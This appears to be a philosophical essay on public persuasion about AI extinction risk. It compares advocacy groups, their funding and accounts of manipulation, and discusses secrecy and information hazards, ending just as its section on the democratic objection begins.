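# Open Advocacy and Managed Information in Public Warnings about AI Risk

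## Who is trying to persuade whom about AI risk

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company employees have tried to convince the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Investors, executives and political groups have tried to convince the same audiences that such warnings are overblown and that heavy regulation would hold back a valuable technology. Between them, they publish open letters, brief lawmakers, pay for videos and advertisements, and spend large sums on elections. Each side accuses the other of misleading people. The ethical question is when such persuasion is legitimate and when it becomes a way of manipulating people or managing what they get to know.

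### The claim and the disagreement about it

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. In the usual account, this happens because people lose control of AI. They give AI systems goals and supervise them less and less, a system takes harmful steps that nobody intended, and if it is capable enough, nobody can stop it. Informed people disagree widely about how likely this is. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest survey in September 2026. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In May and June 2026, a separate expert panel answered a narrower question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the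 world's people within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives that a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

Neither of these is strictly a probability of extinction. The AI Impacts question includes futures in which people survive without power, and the panel's threshold could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive. Individuals also attach their own conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at the AI company Anthropic on making its systems behave as intended, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and companies do not slow down together, according to the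 notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (April 2026), most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species, but the article gives no count to support "most". A researcher could also consistently believe that the danger is not imminent and that the long-run risk is 10 percent.

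The surveys themselves are disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to fill in the 2023 round because he thought its questions took the doomsayers' perspective for granted. The organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four different wordings had produced similar answers, with medians of 5 percent on three and 10 percent on the fourth. That answers much of the complaint about wording, but it doesn't address the effect of people declining to take part. Only about one in ten of those invited to the latest round responded, and if sceptics refuse more often than worriers do, the median comes out too high. It could also be too low, because the organisers think they reached too few researchers at the leading companies, where some of the loudest alarm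 now comes from. Portfolio reports that 51 percent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 percent, which means nearly half gave a lower one, so a speaker who says "experts believe" in either direction leaves out this disagreement.

### The parties

Researchers supply most of the arguments, and they disagree with one another. Campaign groups turn the worried researchers' arguments into demands. The best known are the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety in the United States, ControlAI in Britain, and the activist network PauseAI. Some campaigners want an immediate halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at almost every mental task. Others mainly want people to understand that there may be little time to act. For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars directing this effort at elite institutions. The groups have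 only recently begun to train and pay online video creators to reach everyone else. The Philadelphia Inquirer names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, as the movement's most influential funders. Both invested early in Anthropic.

Many employees of AI companies fear the systems they are building, and leaders of the same company may take different public positions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a July 2026 letter asking for the means to slow AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future, the main political group against strict regulation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates and must name its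 donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz among its other large backers. Its chief rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour more oversight and has received half of its money from Anthropic. Money from the AI business therefore pays for much of the persuasion on both sides.

Industry-backed groups call the worried camp "doomers", and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of the technology. Other critics object to both camps. Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit concerned with fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the influx of money has polarised the field just when AI's effects on civil rights need attention.

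The audience for these warnings is already uneasy about AI, but mostly for reasons other than extinction. Two-thirds of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections said AI will do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. When the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, studied the public's concerns about AI, extinction came last, behind jobs and human relationships. Anyone who wants action on extinction is therefore constantly tempted to talk about other concerns instead.

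### The main acts of persuasion since 2023

- 22 March 2023: signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023: scientists and company heads signed a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, which the organisers announced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).
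- 22 October 2025: a new statement demanded a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Almost 65,000 people signed that month, by the count in the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.
- During 2025: campaigners took the warning directly to lawmakers. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* claims briefings with over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year.
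- 28 July 2026: in "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet.
- November 2026: the midterms ended a campaign in which Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, as NDTV Profit reported.

The demands in this sequence vary much more than the warning does. One letter called for a six-month pause, another for a ban with no end date, and the company employees asked only for the ability to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. So a listener who learns that someone believes in extinction risk does not know what that person wants done about it.

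Open letters are also easier to scrutinize than briefings. Anyone can read an open letter, argue with it and look up who signed, but only the people in the room know what a speaker said at a briefing. A speaker who gives two hundred briefings could in principle say something different at each.

### Advocacy and information stewardship

Advocacy is an open attempt to win support for a view or policy, by a speaker who says who they are and what they want. It need not be balanced. A barrister argues only for their client, and this deceives nobody because everyone in court knows whom each barrister represents. Campaigners can be one-sided too, as long as their listeners know that they are campaigners and what they are campaigning for.

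Information stewardship is a group's practice of deciding what others hear, when, and in what form, to serve a goal the group has chosen. The term is a working label with no settled definition. The practice does not involve lying, and it is not always sinister. A doctor who gives a family bad news in stages is doing something similar. But "stewardship" is a flattering word, because it suggests that someone entrusted the group with the information, and in disputes about AI it is often unclear who did so.

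For years, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, members of the AI safety field worked mostly behind closed doors with researchers, executives and policymakers. Apart from any snobbery, they feared that public attention might set off the race to build superintelligence that they hoped to prevent. The fear had some basis, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, also helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. However, Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, observed that outsiders struggle to trust a group's stated motives when those motives lead to the same behaviour as a deliberate pursuit of power. Transformer's article argues for a mass movement, so it is not a neutral account of the old approach, but it also records a real change, with some of the field's most prominent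 pessimists now on book tours and at street protests.

Meeting in private is not enough to make something information stewardship. ControlAI's staff meet lawmakers privately and say that they tell them about extinction "without mincing words". If that is accurate, and they also make clear who they are and what they want, the meetings are advocacy. The information in a television advertisement could be entirely managed, even if millions of people see it.

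### Two groups with one belief

Real organisations are mixed cases, so it helps to invent two pure ones. Suppose each has a dozen staff and the same donors, and the people in both privately believe advanced AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. That estimate is double the median in the AI Impacts survey but close to its mean, so neither group's view is eccentric. Both want an international halt to the development of superintelligence and, as a first step, support the same national bill, which would restrict the training of the largest AI models.

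The open group publishes all of this on its website. It gives the 20 percent figure, the reasoning behind it and the points where its staff are least sure, names its donors, and says that the bill is a step towards a halt. When its staff meet a legislator who cares about employment, they may well begin with that, but they also say what worries them most, and the legislator can check their account against what they tell everyone else.

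The managing group tells each audience only what will persuade it. It talks to trade unions about layoffs, to parents about chatbots and children, and to the defence committee about foreign hackers. It discusses the 20 percent figure and the halt only with staff and donors. Everything the group says in public is true, and its staff believe it.

A union leader might back the bill after meeting with the managing group because she thinks it will protect her members' jobs. It might do that a little, but its sponsors designed it for something else and would drop the jobs provisions first in a negotiation. She would be supporting a project she has never heard of. If the open group visited her instead, she might say no, or still say yes to protect jobs, but she would know what she was joining.

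The managing group's defence has some merit. Its staff can point out that voters rank extinction last among their worries, that a legislator who hears the word may stop listening, and that campaigners for every cause tailor their message to their audience. They would add that hearing a fact about layoffs has harmed nobody.

One problem with this defence is that the group's 20 percent estimate could easily be wrong. Informed people's estimates range from a few percent or less to 70 percent, though their definitions and timescales differ. Critics can read the open group's reasoning and attack it, but outsiders cannot do this with the managing group because they don't know that the estimate is the reason for its campaign.

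The same distinction applies to groups that think the risk is low. Two industry groups could privately believe that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand and that safety rules mainly protect large companies from small ones. One publishes that view, its reasons and its investors' names. The other talks to farmers about crop yields and to patients about cures, and keeps quiet about the rules it wants to block. If it is wrong for campaigners to manage information in this way, it is also wrong for the second industry group.

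Three criteria distinguish open advocacy from managed information. Transparency means actually disclosing who speaks, who pays, what they seek and how they made the message. Sincerity means that speakers believe what they assert. Respect for the audience's reasoning means offering people considerations they can weigh for themselves, without trying to bypass their judgment. A group can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The group that manages information believes everything it says but discloses almost nothing, while a group that named all its donors and believed all its claims could still try to frighten people so much that they stop thinking.

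## What makes influence manipulative

The managing group's leaflet about layoffs contains nothing false, and the union leader can think it over for as long as she likes. Whether the group has manipulated her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually start by describing it as influence that is neither force nor fair persuasion, but that description also fits a lot of harmless influence. For example, someone who dresses up for a job interview threatens nobody, and their clothes are hardly evidence of how they will work.

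The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised in March 2026) treats how to recognise manipulation and when it is wrong as separate questions. Few philosophers define manipulation as wrong, though many presume it is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs that presumption. Shlomo Cohen thinks it isn't even typically bad, but he counts the small tricks people use to put each other at ease as manipulation. So showing that a campaign manipulates people isn't enough to show that it is wrong.

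The word "manipulation" also covers tactics that don't affect what people think. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives the example of gerrymandering, which can change who wins an election without changing anyone's vote. Messages about AI risk can work only by changing minds, so only accounts of psychological manipulation are relevant here.

### Going around someone's reasoning

If manipulation had to bypass reason, meaning that it produced behaviour without the person's reasoning playing any part, there would be almost no manipulation in politics, because campaigners have no such power over voters. One of the best cases for the view that manipulation bypasses reason is an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a university dean wants a professor called Beth to work harder and hires psychologists who brainwash her into becoming a tireless scholar. Subliminal advertising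 would be another good case if it worked as well as people imagine.

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) gives an example of manipulation that depends on its targets' reasoning. Jones is running for US president and cannot win without religious conservatives. He regularly quotes Scripture in support of his platform, although he very much doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. If the quotations win him votes, he has surely manipulated those voters, but only because they noticed the references, concluded that he was like them, and treated that as grounds for supporting him. An AI lobbyist who appeals to a senator's small-government principles while privately thinking them silly is doing the same thing, and so is a safety campaigner who uses the language of a faith she doesn't hold to win over a bishop.

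Defining manipulation as influence that either bypasses or damages reason would leave out cases that exploit a weakness already there. Gorin considers officials who frighten the public through a compliant press and then propose a "security" bill that will really tighten their own grip on power. The fear damages citizens' reasoning, so they give safety too much weight and examine the bill less carefully. Gorin also considers a doctor who doesn't intend to give a ninety-year-old patient an expensive treatment. The doctor could tell her that 90 percent of patients survive it, but he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10 percent do not, and she turns it down. He has exploited a weakness she already had, without putting her in a panic. The weakness is the framing effect, by which people react differently to the same fact in different words. A campaigner can exploit it with any estimate of AI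 risk, since a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is also a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

Deliberate framing can be manipulative even though someone has to mention one of the two figures first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a crowded subway car. The passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

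Damage to reason is still hard to define. If every non-rational influence damages reason, then graphic pictures of what smoking does to people are manipulative, although they seem a fair way to warn smokers. An appeal to the Golden Rule would also be manipulative when it works by making people imagine how they would feel. If feelings can be part of good reasoning, these examples may not be manipulative. But then some other test has to separate fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones, which the definition was supposed to do.

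### Hidden influence and open pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and could not easily become aware of (quoted by their critic Klenk in *(Online) Manipulation*). The definition fits the doctor's case well, because his patient doesn't notice that his wording determined her decision. It also explains why so many people worry about online persuasion, where the influence is often subtle and companies know a great deal about their users. And it clearly separates manipulation from arguments and threats, which people generally make openly.

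However, some manipulation seems to be open. Klenk borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his grown-up daughter how ill with worry her parents will be if she visits New York. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. He hides nothing, and she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk's online example is a moderate Republican who follows radicals on Twitter. She knows that they are trying to provoke her, and she still ends up resenting the Left more.

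Klenk's further objection is weaker. If manipulation must be hidden, a car buyer who sees through a salesman's flattery has prevented the manipulation. Klenk thinks this makes the victim responsible, and that governments would teach people to spot tricks while leaving the tricksters alone. But Susser and his colleagues merely reserve the word "manipulated" for attempts that succeed. They can still blame the salesman for trying, much as the law punishes attempted fraud.

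Radim Belohrad holds a related view, that manipulators always present intentions that differ from their real ones. This fits the managing group better than the original version does, because the union leader knows that someone is lobbying her but doesn't know their aim. However, nagging is a standard example of manipulation, and a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim.

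Another account, which fits nagging and guilt trips, is that manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who doubts that he should take a drug. His doctor makes clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, but it would have been awkward. Pressure can't be a complete definition of manipulation, because Iago ruins Othello by planting suspicions and doesn't need to pressure him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the account claim only that pressure is one way of manipulating people.

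Even that may be too strong. Constituents who tell their representative that they will vote against her if she supports an AI bill are pressuring her, but they are only taking part in democracy. Joel Rudinow gave a better version in 1978, in which pressure is manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness that leaves the target unable to resist. The father's guilt trip probably meets that condition, but the constituents' warning does not unless fear of losing one's seat counts as such a weakness.

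### Leading people astray

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation has probably had more influence than any other. In 1996 he proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the situation, desires should fit what the person thinks they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to whatever matters most. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these standards. Iago is the best case for the account, because he fills Othello with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Philosophers call this the trickery account, though it covers more than deception. Someone who cites only true facts can still manipulate by stirring up more anger than the facts deserve.

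People disagree about how much anger or guilt a situation deserves, so the account needs to specify whose standards count. Noggle chose the influencer's. He pointed out that lying works the same way, because whether a statement is a lie depends on whether the speaker believes it. By the influencer's standards, the father Barnhill describes does not manipulate his daughter, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel that guilty.

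Noggle's account also has trouble with benevolent influence. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Klenk thinks this is manipulation, but the manager is not trying to give the pupils a false belief or a bad desire, and would be happy if they chose the healthy food for good reasons. The example counts against the account only if the manager is in fact manipulating the pupils. Peer pressure is a harder case for Noggle, because a group can push a newcomer into drinking without misleading him.

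Claudia Mills's account is narrower. She defines a manipulator as someone who offers "bad reasons, disguised as good" and knows that they are bad. Jones fits this definition because he offers voters a shared faith as a reason to support him and knows that he doesn't share it. Mills also observed that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and care whether a reason works rather than whether it justifies anything.

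Gorin noticed that her definition and her observation can conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best. He imagines Candidate Green, who is running for president solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions and knows that she would lose if she centred her campaign on this. Her pollsters tell her what excites voters, and she adopts the most popular position on everything else, whether or not she agrees with it, and argues for these positions persuasively. Once elected, she aggressively pursues emissions policies that most of her own voters oppose. Gorin lets the reader suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. In that case the voters followed good reasons, but Green still seems to have manipulated them. He concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons and sound arguments.

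A defender of Noggle could reply that Green did mislead her voters, because they had a false idea of what she would do in office, and this was relevant to their votes. That would be hard to deny, but the reply doesn't work for a politician in one of Klenk's examples, who wins by making good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. Her voters may get exactly what she promised. Noggle's defender could add a rule that people should not act on insincere influence, but Klenk thinks this comes close to being circular, since manipulation would then mean getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated.

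### The sincere zealot

Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, and he accepted that this can clear a fanatic of manipulation. He wrote that a racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively if he sincerely thinks the fear appropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, changes the case to show how much this concedes. A racist school principal talks to a student from a group with a long history of oppression. He uses an elaborately condescending voice to make her afraid and stop her from thinking clearly, because he believes that fear and submission are the right condition for someone like her. He thinks he is improving her, so on Noggle's account he is not manipulating her.

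Werner then imagines Egon, who is convinced that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Under the account, Egon never manipulates anyone when he lies, flatters or frightens for his own benefit. If he tells someone the truth out of kindness and against his own interests, he does manipulate them, because he is moving them away from what he considers ideal. The account is therefore more lenient towards more self-centred people, which is roughly the opposite of what one would expect.

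Many people in the disputes about AI are confident in their views. A campaigner might be certain that AI will kill everyone within five years and consider terror the only sane response, so she shows parents horrifying films until they can't sleep. By Noggle's definition she isn't manipulating them, because she is moving their emotions towards what she thinks is right. She isn't by Mills's definition either, because she isn't knowingly offering bad reasons. An investor who is equally certain that any regulation would hand the future to a dictatorship could defend stirring up contempt for safety researchers in the same way. Yet by these definitions a more careful campaigner, who thinks the risk justifies worry but not panic, would be manipulating people if she showed the same films.

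Under both definitions, a zealot who invents a statistic is being manipulative, as long as he agrees that voters' beliefs should be true. If he has become enough like Egon to think that the ideal belief for a voter is whichever one produces the right vote, inventing the statistic no longer counts as manipulative under Noggle's definition.

Objective standards, which Jason Hanna defends, would avoid this. But under such standards, how much fear of AI is appropriate depends on how large the danger is, which is what the campaigners disagree about. Everyone who had honestly tried to alarm the public would turn out to have been manipulating it if the danger proved tiny, as would everyone who had honestly tried to calm people down if the danger proved large.

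Noggle later suggested using the influencer's standards to decide whether a person is guilty of manipulation, and objective standards to decide public policy, such as whether doctors may steer patients' choices. Werner objects that outsiders still couldn't tell who was guilty. He also doubts that the account helps people who want to behave well very much, because they have to judge what would be ideal for someone else, and it is unclear how far they should rely on their own values or the other person's.

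He only sketches his positive suggestions, but they fit disputes about AI better than either kind of standard. He suggests that people who care about a listener's good pay attention to disagreement, know the limits of their own judgement, and are willing to discuss the listener's reasons openly. A zealot can believe everything she says and still do none of this. Other people can partly tell whether she does from how she treats someone who disagrees.

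### Indifference to reasons

Klenk himself defines manipulation by what the manipulator neglects. *(Online) Manipulation* defines a manipulator as someone who tries to get a person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether their method reveals to that person the reasons for it. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to harm the person, or even to make them make a mistake. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, in which a speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but now prefers "indifference", because manipulators often plan with great care.

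The account is attractive because it covers so many cases. The nagging teenager, Iago and Candidate Green have little in common, but none of them chose a method in order to help someone else see reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) extends the idea to YouTube's recommendation system, which selects videos to achieve its goal whether or not they give the viewer any reason to watch. The account also deals better with zealots. A campaigner who is completely sincere about the danger still manipulates people if she would use any method that got them to act. If she picked her films because she thought they would help people understand the danger, she is not manipulating them, even if she is wrong about the danger.

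According to Klenk, a picture or a display of emotion can, like an argument, reveal reasons, provided that it helps people recognise those reasons and act on them. His account therefore does not imply that all emotional or visual appeals are manipulative.

The account of manipulation in *Interpersonal Manipulation* may be too broad. Suppose a group drafts ten accurate, relevant and sourced messages about AI risk, tries them out on volunteers, and publishes the one that changes the most minds. One of the paper's two tests is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. The group passes if it drafted only messages that would help people think and would have rejected a misleading one however well it scored. It fails if it would have published whatever scored highest. Two groups could therefore publish the same words, and only one would be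 manipulating its readers.

This seems wrong as a complaint about the message, because the reader gets the same true and relevant information either way, and can check it. Klenk tries to allow for such cases by saying that a marketer who puts up a poster of a new medicine's actual benefits need not care about the ends of everyone who walks past. But his account still requires the marketer to care whether the poster reveals reasons. If she listed the benefits only because facts sell, and would have used a jingle if jingles sold better, she also fails the test, so the example exempts fewer advertisers than it first appears to.

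It makes more sense as a complaint about the group. A group that would publish anything that tested well is accurate only as long as accurate messages test best, so its supporters would be unwise to rely on its next message. Klenk can also say that he isn't condemning anyone yet, because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. Parents constantly manipulate small children, often harmlessly. This makes the verdict easier to accept, but it also makes "manipulative" a much milder criticism than most people intend. Klenk acknowledges that he needs to specify the ideal of revealing reasons in more detail, and that it is hard to avoid classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

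### Four messages about AI risk

To compare the accounts, suppose that safety groups write four messages seeking support for the bill to restrict the training of the largest AI models.

The true argument is an article that gives the 10 percent median from the AI Impacts survey, mentions the low response rate and the critics, and explains why its writers still want the bill. They chose this argument because it sets out their own reasons. The frightening image is a short film of an empty city, with an accurate caption about the same survey. Its makers think the public ought to be frightened. The false statistic is a poster claiming that nine out of ten AI researchers expect AI to kill everyone, which the group behind it knows is untrue. The true claim for an undisclosed purpose is the managing group's leaflet on layoffs, a subject the group chose because it persuades trade unions.

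| Is it manipulation if manipulation is... | True argument with sources | True but frightening image | False statistic | True claim, undisclosed purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bypassing or damaging reason? | No | Yes, if fear stops people from weighing the bill | Not bypassing; damaging, on a broad reading | No |
| hidden influence? | No | No, the appeal to fear is obvious | Yes | Yes, if hiding the aim is enough |
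| pressure? | No | Only if fear itself counts as pressure | No | No |
| trickery? | No | No, since the makers think the fear fits | Yes | Arguably, if the group is diverting attention from what it thinks matters most |
| bad reasons offered as good ones? | No | No, if the makers think the danger is a good reason | Yes | No, layoffs are a real reason |
| indifference to revealing reasons? | No | Only if the makers would have used anything that worked | Yes | Yes |

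The answers would be the same for the opponents of regulation, whose false statistic might be that no serious scientist worries about extinction.

Whether the false statistic counts as manipulation depends heavily on whether the group knows it is false. If the group believed the number, Noggle and Mills would have to treat the poster as an honest mistake. On Klenk's account, it would matter why the group chose the poster, and a group that never checked the figure would struggle to claim that it was trying to show people their reasons.

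The frightening film resembles the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. The advertisement insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear, yet people often treat it as a prime example of political manipulation. Under his 1996 definition, whether such an appeal is manipulative depends on what its makers think of the danger. For someone who thinks that manipulation damages reasoning, it depends on the effect on viewers, which only evidence can settle. Someone might therefore decide that the film's makers did not act manipulatively and still want it off the air.

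The accounts disagree most about the leaflet on layoffs. It isn't manipulative under Mills's definition, because the layoffs are a real reason to support the bill, or under the view that manipulation bypasses or damages reason. It is manipulative for Klenk, and for anyone who, like Belohrad, thinks that hiding one's aims is enough. The disagreement is about whether the union leader needs to know the group's purpose. She might not if she only wanted to learn how many jobs were at risk. But the group is asking her to join a campaign that treats the jobs provisions as expendable, so she has a practical reason to want to know its purpose. Gorin's case of Candidate Green supports the same conclusion. The leaflet would also do badly on the publicity test, which is whether the group could still use its method if she knew about it.

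On all of these accounts, a true statement can be manipulative, as the doctor's survival figure was. Persuasion isn't manipulative on any of them merely because it is one-sided or emotional, unless "bypassing reason" is stretched to cover all feeling. There may be no definition that resolves the conflicts between the accounts. Felicia Ackerman and Cohen both argue that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill advises identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the accusation and asking whether that feature is objectionable. A group accused of concealing its aim from a union can answer the accusation, and others can check the answer. If the group is accused only of being manipulative, the two sides may be using different definitions without realising it.

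## Deciding what the public may know

Even a group that does no public campaigning can manage what people know. Without saying anything false, it can keep quiet about a danger, wait for a better moment to mention it, or describe it as smaller than its own staff think it is. Some silence is proper, depending mostly on what the group is holding back and who needs to know it.

### What people hold back

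People who argue about secrecy in AI often fail to distinguish between four practices: withholding dangerous technical detail, keeping a confidence, leaving out irrelevant information, and hiding one's own assessment of a danger from the people who must decide what to do about it.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea. A capable physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb, for example, may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom also counts drawing attention to public information as a hazard, because an enemy has many possible ways of doing harm and a warning can show him which to try. So an AI company that discovers how to make its model design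 a pathogen has a good reason not to publish the method. It can still say that it has found such a method, how serious the danger is, and why it won't give details.

This definition is very broad. Almost any important truth might cause some harm, including a warning about extinction, so calling something an information hazard doesn't show that anyone should withhold it. Bostrom was cataloguing harms without weighing them against benefits, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

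People can be candid about their own opinions and still keep other people's remarks in confidence. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of the most advanced AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he calls for much more candour, but says he isn't free to repeat everything he hears at dinners with elected officials. This is consistent, because the officials should decide whether to publish their own remarks.

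Everyone also leaves out most of what they believe. An economist who testifies about AI and call-centre wages needn't add her views on extinction. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) planned a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would omit. Readers lose little, since they can look these up. Whether an omission matters depends on what the listener is trying to decide, which is why the union leader needed to know the campaign's real aim.

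Suppose a policy adviser privately thinks that AI will probably kill everyone, but tells a senator only that it might help terrorists. She is hiding her own assessment, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, wasn't told to her in confidence, and bears directly on what the senator has to decide. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs could perhaps help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence could wipe humanity out and that this could start in as little as three years.

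One person may have several reasons for silence at once. A safety tester might know how to defeat a model's safeguards, have promised the company not to discuss the model before its launch, and believe that the launch would be reckless. The danger of misuse and the promise are good reasons not to describe the method. But if a minister asks her about the company's safety, they don't entitle her to let the minister think she has no serious concerns. She could say that she has concerns but cannot discuss them.

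### The case for stewardship

Someone who defends hiding assessments of this kind could argue as follows:

1. The group understands the danger better than the public and most politicians do.
2. If it said plainly what it believes, people would panic, misunderstand or stop listening.
3. Plain warnings would also draw more companies and governments into a race to build superintelligence.
4. So the group does more good by deciding what others hear, and when.

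The claim to superior knowledge is partly true. People who have spent ten years studying how AI systems fail know more about it than a typical legislator, and MIRI says that some policymakers lack the background to check its claims or reason deeply about them. But no one can work out from knowledge of AI whether China would keep a treaty, or how much risk a society should accept in return for better medicine. The experts surveyed by AI Impacts also disagree widely about the risk. To justify their role, stewards would have to know better than other experts too, which is hard to find out if they explain their reasoning only to people who already share it. MIRI continues its discussions with very technical audiences partly to test its own reasoning, which it calls "putting ourselves on trial".

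There is little sign of panic so far. Open letters have warned of extinction since 2023, and the Seismic Foundation still found extinction at the bottom of the public's list of worries about AI. This doesn't prove that people would stay calm if they came to believe the warnings. Misunderstanding is a more realistic fear, but silence is often a poor remedy for it. Bostrom points out that partial information is sometimes the danger, and that the best response may then be to provide more. In other cases, he says, it helps to choose the format and context carefully. Understatement can also mislead people. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one commenter observed that people have learned to dismiss anyone who warns of a tiny chance of enormous consequences. Soares replied that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is tiny, and that people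 who fall back on this argument do a lot of damage.

Most defenders of silence probably fear ridicule more than panic. They talk about the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people treat as respectable, and expect politicians to ignore anyone who steps outside it. Soares's evidence against this comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. So bluntness doesn't always get a speaker dismissed, even by serious people. But most elected officials declined to comment, although some praised the book privately, and most of the famous people the two men emailed without an introduction didn't answer. The sample is also small, and they chose it themselves. The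 officials' reluctance to repeat their private praise in public suggests that they, at least, still think the subject is risky.

The fear of encouraging a race has some historical basis, since Bostrom's later book played a part in the founding of OpenAI. But it was a better reason for silence in 2014, when few people took superintelligence seriously, than it is now that leading companies openly try to build it. Nearly everyone who could build it already knows the idea, so a campaigner who keeps quiet today hides it mainly from voters and legislators who might restrain the builders. Concealment can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

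Still, Bostrom warns against assuming that further discussion of a public idea is harmless, and governments could yet join the race in earnest. When an interviewer asked US Vice President J.D. Vance whether his government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. He had recently read *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress. Some of Soares's friends took the answer to mean that Vance was intent on racing, but Soares was pleased that Vance was thinking about the real problem. The answer shows that a politician can take a warning seriously and still think first of a rival, but not that the warning made Vance keener to race.

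Even if the group is right about all three, it would still have to use its control well. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought many insiders owe their power mainly to their access to secrets. In AI policy, a reputation for moderation can bring grants, jobs and invitations, so someone who understates the risk may not know whether she does it for the public good or for her career. Bostrom adds that each convenient exception can weaken the fragile norm of truthful reporting. A group that wants the public to believe its later warnings has a particular reason to protect that norm.

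### The democratic objection

The democratic objection to stewardship is that decisions about AI bind everyone, citizens cannot correct errors they cannot see, and nobody authorised the stewards.

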